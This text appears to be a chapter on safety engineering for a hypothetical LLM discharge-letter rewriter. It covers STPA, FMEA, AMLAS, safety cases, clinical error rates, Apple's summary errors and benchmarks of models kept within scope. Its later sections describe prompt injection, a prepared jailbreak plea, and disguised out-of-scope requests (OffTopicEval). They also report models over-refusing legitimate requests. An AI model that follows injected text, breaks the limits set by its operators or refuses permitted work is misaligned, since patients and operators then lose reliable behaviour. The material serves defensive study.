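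Engineers who follow ISO 21448, the car standard for hazards that arise without a component fault, look for an insufficiency in the function and a triggering condition that turns it into a hazard. For example, a camera may work as built and still miss an obstacle in low sun. For Plain Letter, a triggering condition might be the abbreviation "OD", which British prescribers use for "once daily" but which can also mean an overdose or the right eye. The rewritten letter could tell a patient to put a tablet in their eye even though every component is working as built.

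*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a conventional analysis can miss a hazard. It considers a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The perception software might wrongly classify a road as suitable, so that drivers let go where they still need to steer. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, analysts rate severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability. In this example, they put unintended activation in the lowest class, which carries no special safety requirements, reasoning that the driver remains responsible for the car.

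An analysis of the same feature under ISO 21448 found that severe injuries were possible in a situation that drivers could normally, but not always, control. The remaining risk therefore had to be assessed further. The paper assumes, for illustration, that this risk is too high, so it adds a requirement for different kinds of sensors to confirm that the car is on a suitable road.

One clause in Plain Letter's statement could mislead its developers in the same way. Under this clause, the original letter remains the hospital's instruction, so the developers could argue that the patient is responsible for checking the rewrite, and so rate every error as minor. The clause may matter in a legal dispute, but a patient who has read only the rewrite has nothing to check it against.

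### One pass of STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, starts instead with what people stand to lose. It is based on the view that many accidents in complex systems come from unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. The analysis has four steps.

In Step 1 the analyst names the losses, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would prevent the hazards. One loss for Plain Letter is an injured patient. A related hazard is that the patient follows medicine instructions that differ from the doctor's current ones. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that the instructions the patient follows must match the doctor's current ones.

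In Step 2 the analyst draws the control structure, which shows each controller, what it controls and what feedback it receives. The doctor controls the letter by signing and correcting it. The portal controls what the patient sees, and the patient controls which tablets to take. Feedback should run from the patient's symptoms through the ward to the doctor. The drawing, unlike the clauses, shows that nobody at the hospital ever sees the rewrite.

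Step 3 is to look for unsafe control actions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) uses a checklist of six ways an action can become unsafe. Here is the checklist applied to one action, the portal displaying the rewrite.

| The action is | Unsafe example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The portal shows only the original because the rewrite would exceed 250 words, and a patient with 16 changes of medicine misreads it |
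| Incorrect | The portal shows a rewrite without "stop ibuprofen" |
| Mistimed | The rewrite appears three days after the patient goes home and has started taking tablets from memory |
| In the wrong order | The rewrite loads before the original, and the patient closes the page |
| Prolonged | The portal still shows the rewrite after the doctor has corrected the letter |
| Stopped early | The portal deletes the rewrite after 30 days, but the patient must change the dose on day 60 |

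In Step 4 the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen. The portal might keep an outdated rewrite because the hospital's record system sends each letter once, when it is signed, and sends nothing when a doctor corrects it. The lack of feedback also makes the error harder to catch. For example, a worried patient might ring the ward and read out the rewrite while the nurse looks at the corrected letter and assumes that they are reading the same text.

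The clause questions had already identified the case of the corrected letter, but STPA finds a cause that somebody can fix. It also finds the case of the patient with 16 changes, which the clause questions missed because the portal complied with the statement when it withheld the rewrite. Both results depend on including the portal, the patient and the ward in the analysis, so an STPA of the language model alone would have found neither.

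Applying STPA to real AI systems has also revealed hazards outside the model. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) covers three systems: a sepsis alarm for premature babies, an automated insulin doser, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author gathered information from developers, publications and users, and drew nine control diagrams. The losses considered ranged from a baby's death to a loss of creativity. Some unsafe actions came from malfunctions, while others came from poor design decisions, misuse or bad communication between teams. A recurring cause was the lack of feedback between teams that depended on each other's work, for example when developers trained a model on a dataset that another group had collected earlier.

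The sepsis case shows how much the intended use affects the analysis, even when the alarm's code is the same. The alarm gives physicians information if they are free to ignore it. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm constrains their decisions and is placed higher in the control diagram.

The study shows that STPA can produce a plausible list, but not that the list is complete. The researchers checked their results against existing literature and consulted experts, a weaker test than comparing the results with later accidents. They also acknowledge that the analyst's values affect the outcome, and that control and feedback are a crude way to describe people who make decisions together.

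An earlier study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), applied both FMEA and STPA to an image generator. The researchers first held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who had built or evaluated such systems. They then applied both methods to each of three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with others in a product, and an artist's use of it. They found social and ethical problems as well as functional ones, without changing either method and with little information about the model itself. Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, or 60 to 72 hours in total, and the researchers did not consider them full analyses.

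Hong and colleagues wanted to make this work practical for ordinary software. They chose a chatbot that recommends walking trails as their example because it looks harmless. With help from GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. One hazard they would not otherwise have anticipated was that the system could recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. They designed controls for only three of the 50, concerning personalisation, monitoring and withdrawal of consent, so their paper demonstrates a method but gives little evidence that the resulting product would be safer.

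### Letting a language model draft the list

The model analysed all 145 of those losses in a few minutes for under two dollars. Hong and colleagues conclude that language models can make hazard analysis routine, provided people supervise the critical steps. By 2026 the disagreement was mainly about who should write the first draft of the analysis.

The 2025 review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* reports that language models speed up drafting and offer new ideas about failures, but score them inconsistently. In the radiotherapy study by Nair and colleagues, team members used four language models to propose failures that two earlier expert analyses had missed. The team removed 44 of the 190 candidates as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new failure modes. Three of these exceeded the team's threshold for high risk, including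 the skipped quality checks described above. The models' risk numbers averaged 110, compared with 36 for the experts, mostly because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, is less worried about errors in the model's list than about its effect on the engineer who reads it. The list influences which kinds of hazard the engineer considers relevant. The engineer spends time checking it instead of looking for what is missing, and doubts any hazard that the model did not mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the whole analysis. Siddique argues that these four effects multiply. If each left the engineer with 80% of their ability to find further hazards (an invented figure), about 41% would remain.

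The remedy is to change the order of work. Siddique compares four arrangements, the riskiest of which has the model draft the list and a person review it. In another, people and the model work separately, and somebody then combines their lists. In a third, the model only formats and cross-references. In the last, a person writes the first list and then asks the model to find gaps. Siddique argues that a more capable model would not remove the problem, because reviewers may find it even harder to notice what an impressive draft leaves out.

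The theory draws on well-known research into how people rely on automation, but Siddique did not test it on safety engineers, and the claim that they would spend 60 to 70% of their effort on checking is an estimate. Nair and colleagues' results don't contradict the theory, since experts had analysed the radiotherapy software twice before anyone consulted a language model, and the team agreed on its own scores without looking at the models' scores. Their study shows that a model can add to a human list, but not what would have happened if the experts had started with the model's output.

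*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes software intended to make model-drafted STPA safer. For every control action, the tool creates a slot for each of four types of unsafe action, and the model must fill the slot or justify leaving it empty. The tool also checks for vague wording and unverified standards, and blocks the PDF report until the errors are fixed or an engineer gives a reason for overriding the block. On 20 adversarial test prompts, a set of 21 rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. The researchers also report that an earlier jump to full coverage of their principles for AI tools disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled settings.

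The slots prevent the model from skipping a box, but the model also draws the control structure that determines which boxes exist. If it leaves out the daughter who fills her father's pill box, the tool creates no slots for her actions. Siddique expects a reviewer to miss this kind of gap. So Plain Letter's pharmacist and developers should first write their own list, which would take perhaps a day, and then ask a model what they have forgotten.

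### Apple's news summaries

Apple's notification summaries can be used to test the method on a released feature. They came to iPhones with iOS 18.1 in 2024 and shortened alerts from apps, including news apps. Engadget's *Apple will more clearly label Apple Intelligence notification summaries soon* lists some of the summaries that the BBC complained about. One falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. Another stated that a darts player had won the world championship before he had played in the final, and a third that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

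In a statement to Engadget, Apple described the summaries as an optional way "to briefly view information from apps" and open the full details when users choose. *The AI wars have begun with Apple vs the BBC* (McNally, 2025) quotes a shorter version, that users can "scan for key details". As a purpose statement, this identifies the user, the input and roughly what the user does with the output, but it does not define a correct summary. The false report about Mangione was brief, came from an app's alert and let users open the original with a tap, so it satisfied nearly everything Apple had promised.

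An output clause would have exposed the risk of false headlines. Plain Letter's clause requires that the rewrite add nothing to the letter, and the equivalent for Apple would require that a summary report only events in the alert. An analyst who asks how the feature could violate this clause would almost immediately identify the failure "added: an event that did not happen".

This is serious because the input clause, "information from apps", covers both a group chat about dinner and a report of a killing, and on the widest reading the feature has to be good enough for both. An invented detail about dinner sends somebody to the wrong restaurant. In a news alert, the same kind of error becomes a false report about a real person under the BBC's name. Nadal and the BBC didn't have to use the feature to be harmed by it, so an analyst who considered only its users would have missed them. Listing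 stakeholders, as in STPA, would have identified them.

This is easier to see in hindsight, and Apple may have had a stricter specification internally. Its engineers may also have listed the hazard and judged it too rare to matter. That judgement is risky at large scale. To use invented figures, if 1 news summary in 100,000 contained a false headline, ten million summaries a day would include 100 false headlines.

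Apple first promised a clearer label. Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta* reports that the company then suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in the test version of iOS 18.3. The same update put summaries in italics, warned new users of unexpected results, and let people switch off summaries for a single app from the lock screen. The suspension removed the hazard for news by narrowing the input clause. The italics and the warning left the error rate unchanged and relied on readers to be more careful.

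TechRadar's *Jag har stängt av den här Apple Intelligence-funktionen i iOS 26*, an article in Swedish, reports that iOS 26 fully restored the feature for news, with a notice that errors may occur. In the reviewer's experience, it now omitted important details more often than it got things wrong. *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (Pearl, 2026) describes the notice on news summaries as a big red warning. The TechRadar reviewer suggests that readers turn summaries off for news and other apps where accuracy is especially important. Each user would then have to set the exclusion that Apple had removed.

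## From hazards to requirements, tests and a safety argument

Plain Letter's hazard table includes a rewrite that leaves out "stop ibuprofen". The table gives only a rough probability for this hazard and sets no limit on how often it may occur, so no test result could count as a fail. The developers have to turn each hazard into a requirement that a tester can check. They then need letters to test with and an argument that connects the results to patient safety.

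### Putting a number on a hazard

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for assuring the safety of machine-learning components, such as the part of a car that recognises pedestrians. In six stages, engineers decide which of the product's safety requirements depend on the component, restate them in measurable terms, prepare data, train the model, verify it on separate data, and test it inside the product. At each stage, they also write part of the safety argument.

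Restating the requirements precisely enough for a model is difficult. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or close to it. A model that processes images needs a more exact requirement, so the engineers require the box it draws around a pedestrian to be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would fit. They might also require it to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in a defined range of lighting and in any pose. Hawkins and colleagues want these measures to reflect harm, because some errors are more dangerous than others of the same kind. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph.

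Plain Letter's developers can work backwards from the harm to a requirement. Suppose the hospital accepts at most one injury from an omitted medicine change per 100,000 letters that contain a change. AMLAS suggests taking such limits from the performance of an existing system, from standards, or from the views of experts and users. On the earlier guesses, one patient in five ignores the original letter and one in twenty of those comes to harm, so one omission in 100 causes an injury. The requirement is then that Plain Letter omits a medicine change from at most 1 in 1,000 letters that contain one. If four patients in five ignored the original, the limit would be 1 in 4,000.

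Other hazards lead to quite different requirements, and some of these don't concern the language model at all.

| Hazard | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The rewrite omits "stop ibuprofen" | Plain Letter omits a medicine change in at most 1 in 1,000 letters that contain one | Pharmacists compare about 3,000 rewrites with their letters |
| The rewrite invents a daily dose of methotrexate | If the letter gives no dose, the rewrite gives none | Pharmacists check 300 rewrites of letters with phrases like "usual dose" |
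| The portal keeps a rewrite after the doctor corrects the letter | The portal removes the old rewrite within a minute | Testers correct 50 dummy letters and time the removal |
| The doctor types 100 mg instead of 10 mg | The portal shows only the original if a dose exceeds the hospital's maximum | Testers enter dummy letters with tenfold doses |

The last requirement changes what the product does, so the developers have to add it to the purpose statement. In the current statement, the product withholds a rewrite only when it would be too long.

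### How many letters to test

Suppose the pharmacists check n letters that contain a medicine change and find no omissions. If the true omission rate were 1 in 1,000, the probability of this result would be 0.999 to the power of n, which falls below 5% at 2,995 letters. The rule of three approximates this calculation by putting the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. The developers therefore need about 3,000 letters without an omission. With one omission, the bound rises to about 4.75/n, so they need about 4,750 letters, and with two they need about 6,300.

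They have to choose one of these plans before they start. If they test 3,000 letters and extend the test to 4,750 after finding one omission, a feature with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, recommending that experts agree on a threshold during design.

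The 3,000-letter test, which allows no omissions, takes less work but often fails a good feature. If Plain Letter's true omission rate were 1 in 3,000, a third of the required maximum, it would have only a 37% chance of passing. Its chance of passing the 4,750-letter test, which allows one omission, would be 53%.

One hospital can feasibly run either test. If half of its 700 eligible letters a week contain a medicine change, it can collect 3,000 such letters in under nine weeks. The pharmacists need 250 hours to check them at five minutes a letter.

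If hospitals nationwide put 500,000 such letters a year through Plain Letter, the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 500 omissions a year and, on the earlier guesses, about five injuries. To show a rate of 1 in 100,000, the developers would have to spend 25,000 hours checking 300,000 letters and find no omissions. They are unlikely to manage that through testing alone. It would be more practical to add ordinary software that looks in the rewrite for each medicine named in the letter and withholds the rewrite if one is missing.

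The sample also has to contain the right letters. AMLAS calls for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For Plain Letter, relevant data are signed, typed discharge letters to adults. A complete set includes long medicine lists and lists that run onto a second page. The answer key, a pharmacist's list of the changes in each letter, has to be accurate, and the mix of wards and patients has to be balanced. The developers also have to exclude any letters they used while adjusting their instructions to the model, since they have already fitted the feature to those.

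AMLAS mainly covers models that engineers train in-house on labelled examples. A team that buys access to a language model usually can't inspect the model's training data, so most of the team's evidence has to come from tests of the finished feature.

### The argument in words

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a single car feature, emergency braking for pedestrians. It follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which yields 34 items of safety evidence.

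Part of the argument for Plain Letter might look like this:

- Goal: Plain Letter is acceptably safe for the use in its purpose statement.
- Context: the purpose statement, the hazard table and the hospital's limits on injuries.
- Strategy: argue separately that the developers have controlled each hazard.
- Goal for one hazard: omitted medicine changes injure at most one patient per 100,000 letters that contain a change.
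  - Plain Letter omits a change in at most 1 in 1,000 such letters. Evidence: no omissions in 3,000 letters.
  - The test letters represent those in the purpose statement. Evidence: the record of how the developers drew the sample.
  - The pharmacists notice omissions. Evidence: the share they found of omissions that the developers had planted.
  - At most one omission in 100 leads to an injury. Evidence: none yet.

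In GSN, a small diamond marks a claim that still needs support. Here that is the claim about injuries, on which the limit of 1 in 1,000 depends. The developers could test one of the two guesses behind that claim by tracking how many patients open the original letter. Without the diagram, they might have spent all their money on a larger sample of letters.

### A safety case for a telephone agent

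Aftab (2025) carried out this kind of analysis on a product in use in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York. The product, which he gives the pseudonym Hinata, telephones patients of several NHS trusts after cataract surgery. It asks about five symptoms (significant redness, severe pain, disturbed vision, new floaters and flashing lights) and then decides whether the patient needs a clinical review. Although Hinata is a conversational system, its purpose is about as narrow as Plain Letter's.

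Aftab began with a taxonomy of how such agents fail, covering software, hardware, users and surroundings. The software part follows a conversation from start to finish. The agent can transcribe speech wrongly, misunderstand it, choose the wrong next step or give a confusing reply, and the interface can mislead the patient. He lists causes for each failure. For example, a strong accent or a noisy room can cause a wrong transcription, and too few training examples can cause a misunderstanding.

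Aftab first tried the approach on prototypes. One calculated daily insulin doses for women with diabetes in pregnancy, and its worst hazard was an overdose caused by confusing pounds with kilograms. Reading 154 pounds (70 kilograms) as 154 kilograms would more than double a dose based on weight. He required the agent to name the unit and have the patient confirm the value. The agent could still be confidently wrong about a plausible number, and he had not built a way to detect this, so he marked the corresponding claim in the safety case as unsupported.

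Aftab analysed Hinata using SHARD, a method in which the analyst checks whether each flow of information in a system could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. Many of the problems he found began where the software interprets the patient's words, but some involved the human supervisor, whose entries take priority over the software's. A supervisor might fill in the symptoms before the call has finished, so Aftab recommended locking the fields until Hinata reads out its summary.

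He reduced the results to four failure modes, two in the software and two in the supervisor's work, and four hazards: referring too few patients, referring too many, referring late, and misidentifying the patient. In workshops, developers and clinicians gave missed referrals a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 2. The product, 8, is "undesirable" on the NHS scale, because a missed retinal detachment can cause a patient to lose their sight. Unnecessary referrals scored 2 for both severity and likelihood, and the product, 4, is acceptable.

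Aftab then derived requirements in layers. The table follows one chain that is meant to prevent missed referrals.

| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| Design recommendation | Add a fallback for speech that the software cannot classify |
| System requirement | The fallback starts when the model's confidence drops below a validated threshold |
| Model requirement | The model detects out-of-scope speech with at least 90% accuracy |
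| Data requirement | The training data contain at least 20 examples of such speech |

Other requirements set a minimum of 90% for overall accuracy and for recall, the share of critical symptoms that the model recognises when patients mention them. The developers must also retrain the model at least quarterly, or when its accuracy in use falls by more than 3%.

The main claim in the safety case is that Hinata is acceptably safe for follow-up after surgery "within the defined clinical pathway". Each hazard has its own sub-goal. The argument about missed referrals is split by stage of the conversation, with test scores as evidence for the claims about the model and training records as evidence for those about the data. Separate confidence arguments justify the assumptions, such as that the list of five symptoms is complete.

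The 90% thresholds are the weakest part because they came from agreement with the developers, informed by the developers' own statistical analysis, rather than from a tolerable rate of harm. A recall of 90% allows the software to miss 100 of every 1,000 critical symptoms that patients report. Hinata also asks patients to confirm a summary, and two people review calls when the software is uncertain or as part of routine sampling. But a confident mistake doesn't trigger the review for uncertainty, so it can be caught only if the patient corrects the summary or the call is sampled. If patients corrected nine in ten of those mistakes (an invented figure), 10 in 1,000 would remain before any sampling.

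The requirement and the goal in the argument about out-of-scope speech also don't match. The requirement is for 90% accuracy, while the goal refers to 90% confidence, and a model can be 90% confident and wrong.

Aftab interviewed three people about the result, one technical and two clinical, in two sessions of about 40 and 30 minutes. The interviewees found the hazards realistic. The medical director valued the safety case as a "governance wrapper" that could help assure a board, and the chief technology officer thought it forced people to cover everything. He also called a good spread of data probably the most fundamental part of safety. Both the technical and clinical interviewees relied on a human fallback. The interviews are reasonable evidence that clinicians and engineers can use the document, but weak evidence that the list of hazards is complete, because all three interviewees already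 knew the product or the pathway. Aftab acknowledges that the sample was small and included no patients.

### Error rates in clinical summaries

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted the errors GPT-4 made when writing clinical notes from transcripts of mock GP consultations, a task closer to Plain Letter's. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, varying the instructions and the workflow, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors checked every note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

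| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctors checked | 12,999 sentences in the notes | 49,590 sentences in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |

Of the hallucinations, 43% were inventions and about 30% were negations, which contradicted a clinically relevant fact. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Plain Letter's developers should therefore give omissions at least as much attention as hallucinations.

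The percentages would also look larger in a requirement for whole letters, because they are measured per sentence. A note had about 29 sentences on average, so a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence means 0.42 hallucinations per note. The 84 major hallucinations average almost one for every five notes.

With better instructions, major omissions fell from 61 to none in 25 notes over one series of experiments. But with a sample this small, major omissions could still occur in as many as 11% of notes, at 95% confidence. The researchers also chose their best instructions by comparing results on the same transcripts, so they would need new transcripts to confirm the improvement. In another experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it. This produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 in an experiment without that step.

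The paper reports no funding and no competing interests, but all its authors worked for Tortus AI, and their baseline instructions came from the company's product. The senior clinicians who made the final decisions on errors were also part of the internal team. The company therefore had an interest in low error rates, although it published its prompts and failed experiments.

*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* is a more recent study from a 290-bed hospital in Japan. It used the same definitions of severity and found 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major, and one major omission. Five of the six invented details were major. Hallucinations outnumbered omissions, the reverse of the GPT-4 notes, so developers can't safely assume that a different task will produce the same mix of errors.

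*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, gives hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, of which only two tested the system on data from elsewhere and only one analysed risks to patients. Some studies report average ratings instead of error counts, and those averages can't show whether a feature meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), for example, AI-written notes scored 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety and physicians' notes scored 4.50.

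### What a passed test can miss

A feature can meet its overall requirement and still fail often on one kind of instruction. Suppose 1 in 500 letters with a medicine change tells the patient to restart methotrexate, and Plain Letter omits that instruction half the time. That is 1 omission in 1,000 letters, so the feature would just meet its requirement if it made no other errors. A sample of 3,000 letters would contain only about six of these instructions. The developers need a separate test for each medicine with a potentially fatal error, and 300 letters without a failure would put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for that medicine. They should report these results separately, because letters chosen to be difficult can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

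Risk scales can also hide rare failures. Asgari and colleagues give their lowest likelihood rating to every error that occurs in under 1% of cases. An omission rate of 1 in 150 would get the same rating as 1 in 100,000, although at national scale the first would mean more than 3,000 omissions a year and the second only five.

The people who mark the rewrites also make mistakes. Deschepper, in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, notes that automated scores often fail to capture clinical relevance and safety, which leaves much of the work to experts. But experts disagree even on simple tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Extracting Cognitive Exam Dates and Scores*, pairs of reviewers judged whether ChatGPT had correctly and completely extracted the dates and results of two dementia tests. They disagreed on at least one question for 69 of 309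 notes (22%). There were 62 disagreements about completeness and 26 about correctness, which is a problem for anyone counting omissions.

Judgements of safety are even less consistent. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Nigeria, measured agreement between clinicians on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on whether health advice was safe was only 0.44 to 0.50, lower than for the other qualities they rated. The researchers suggest that clinicians differ in how much risk they tolerate and how much cautionary wording they expect.

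Plain Letter's purpose statement reduces this problem, since a pharmacist can check "every medicine that the letter starts, stops or changes" more objectively than "safe". The developers can also measure the remaining error by planting omissions. If the pharmacists find 40 of 50, they miss about one in five, so finding no errors in 3,000 letters supports a limit of only 1 in 800. The developers would need 3,750 letters to support 1 in 1,000. Discussion between markers may help as well. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye images in which the same model's measured errors fell by 30% when three specialists set the reference answers by resolving their disagreements together instead of by majority vote.

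All of this effort can be misleading if the test data don't match the purpose statement, as in the gall bladder case. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men accounted for 93.6% of its training data, although hospitals would use it for both sexes.

A test can include every kind of letter covered by the purpose statement but in the wrong proportions, which can be less obvious than a missing group of patients. Suppose Plain Letter omits a medicine change in 1 in 5,000 surgical letters but in 1 in 400 letters from medical wards, where the lists are longer. If 90% of the test letters are surgical, the expected rate is about 1 in 2,300, well within the limit. If the hospital uses the feature equally for both, the rate is about 1 in 740 and breaks the requirement. The developers could have avoided this by drawing letters at random from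 all eligible wards, or by reporting a rate for each.

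## Keeping a general model inside a narrow purpose

Plain Letter's purpose statement rules out answering questions and giving advice on symptoms, but the product's language model can do both. It can also write a poem or check a tax return, because the developers bought access to a general model instead of building one that only rewrites letters. The statement describes the product only if something in the product enforces it. Otherwise, the hazard table and the 3,000 test letters cover a small part of what the feature might do.

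*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) treats advice outside a feature's declared scope as something to test for, alongside harmful content. In its example, an assistant on a clinical research platform should answer only questions about configuring the software, but a user asks it for a diagnosis. Even a correct diagnosis could breach regulatory limits or professional norms.

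Developers can restrict the model's inputs or outputs, give it instructions, screen requests with a separate program, or retrain it.

### Restricting the input and the output

Plain Letter's best protection is that it has no text box. Patients can only press a button, so they cannot ask about a fever or use clever wording to get around its limits.

But the letter itself is free text. If the doctor wrote "Mrs Ahmed asks whether she can fly next week", the model might answer her question in the rewritten letter. A letter could also contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction, a problem called prompt injection. A deliberate attack is unlikely when a hospital doctor has to sign every letter, but doctors do paste in text from emails and referral forms.

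The developers could also restrict the output by having the model fill in a form, with fields for each medicine, its dose and an action (start, stop or change). Ordinary software would reject any other action and build the rewrite from a template with no field for advice about flying. However, the reason for the stay and the warning signs can't come from a menu, so they would still need free text, where advice could appear. The software would also accept a wrong entry, such as "start" for a medicine the patient should stop, because both are valid actions.

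Many features need a text box. Suppose a later version of Plain Letter lets patients ask what a word or abbreviation in their letter means. "What does 'bd' mean?" would be in scope, but "Is this rash from my new tablets?" would not. Patients would type both questions into the same box, so the feature needs a way to tell them apart.

### Instructions in the system prompt

The easiest method is to write the limits into the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested how well such prompts work in medicine. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act as decision-support tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised as medical devices. The models were allowed to support a clinician's judgement but not to give a specific diagnosis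 or treatment instruction, especially in an emergency. They then asked the models for advice in five specialties, first on preventive care and then on an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, and ran each scenario five times.

Both models kept to the rules in their final answers on preventive care. In the emergencies, GPT-4 broke them in all 25 answers and Llama-3 in 13 (52%). Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance did not change the overall rates. The researchers had also prepared a plea from a "desperate intern" to get the models to break the rules, but in most cases they didn't need it.

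All the advice was clinically appropriate, which makes the result harder to judge. Some of it, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, suited only trained clinicians. But the models also suggested naloxone for an opioid overdose, which a bystander can give, and a model that strictly followed its instructions would have withheld that suggestion. The study covered only two models, both from 2024, and Weissman and colleagues note that other prompts might have worked better. In Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, Weissman says it is very hard to keep a language model focused on the use a regulator approved.

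### OffTopicEval

The 2025 benchmark *OffTopicEval* measures this problem on a much larger scale. It tests 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for bank customers and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt gives the assistant's role, what it may and must not do, and a fallback reply, with examples.

Each assistant received three kinds of request:

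- In-scope requests, 50 for each assistant, which ChatGPT-5 wrote and three people checked.
- Plain out-of-scope requests, which were 3,351 factual exam questions on unrelated subjects.
- Disguised out-of-scope requests, in which another language model had reworded the exam questions to look like the assistant's normal business.

Averaged over the twelve models in the main English comparison, the assistants accepted 88% of in-scope requests and refused 70% of plain out-of-scope requests, but only 26% of disguised ones. The researchers also ran the tests in Chinese and Hindi.

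The benchmark combines these results into a single score. For GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the assistants accepted 99.32% of in-scope requests and refused 80.42% of plain and 35.82% of disguised out-of-scope requests. The two refusal rates average 58.12%. The score is the harmonic mean of acceptance and average refusal:

2 × 99.32 × 58.12 / (99.32 + 58.12) = 73.33

A harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so an assistant that refuses everything scores 0 instead of the 50 it would get with an ordinary average.

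The table shows English results for five open-weight models, followed by the six closed models, which users can reach only through their makers' services.

| Model | In-scope accepted (%) | Plain out-of-scope refused (%) | Disguised out-of-scope refused (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
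| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |

Mistral 24B and Qwen-3 235B score about two points apart, but Mistral refuses more than a quarter of proper requests, while Qwen answers most disguised requests. That difference would matter a great deal to a hospital, so a developer should look at the three rates separately.

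Using a step-by-step reasoning mode did not reliably help. Seven Qwen models had an average English score of 44 with it and 55 without it. The 30B model was an exception, and its score rose from 65 to 89 with reasoning on.

The researchers tried two remedies, each an instruction added after the user's request. One reminds the model to focus on the system prompt. The other tells it to restate the request as briefly as possible before responding, which tends to remove the disguise.

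| Model | Original score | With reminder | With restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.9 | 95.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.1 | 91.9 | 83.2 |
| Phi-4 15B | 71.9 | 86.8 | 88.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.9 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 71.4 | 83.6 |

These gains are large for a single added instruction, but they don't carry over to every model. With the reminder, Gemma accepted only 37% of in-scope requests and Flash-Lite 57%. In Hindi, the reminder cut Mistral's acceptance from 67% to 19%. A team that adds such an instruction therefore has to repeat its in-scope tests in every language the product supports.

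### Newer results

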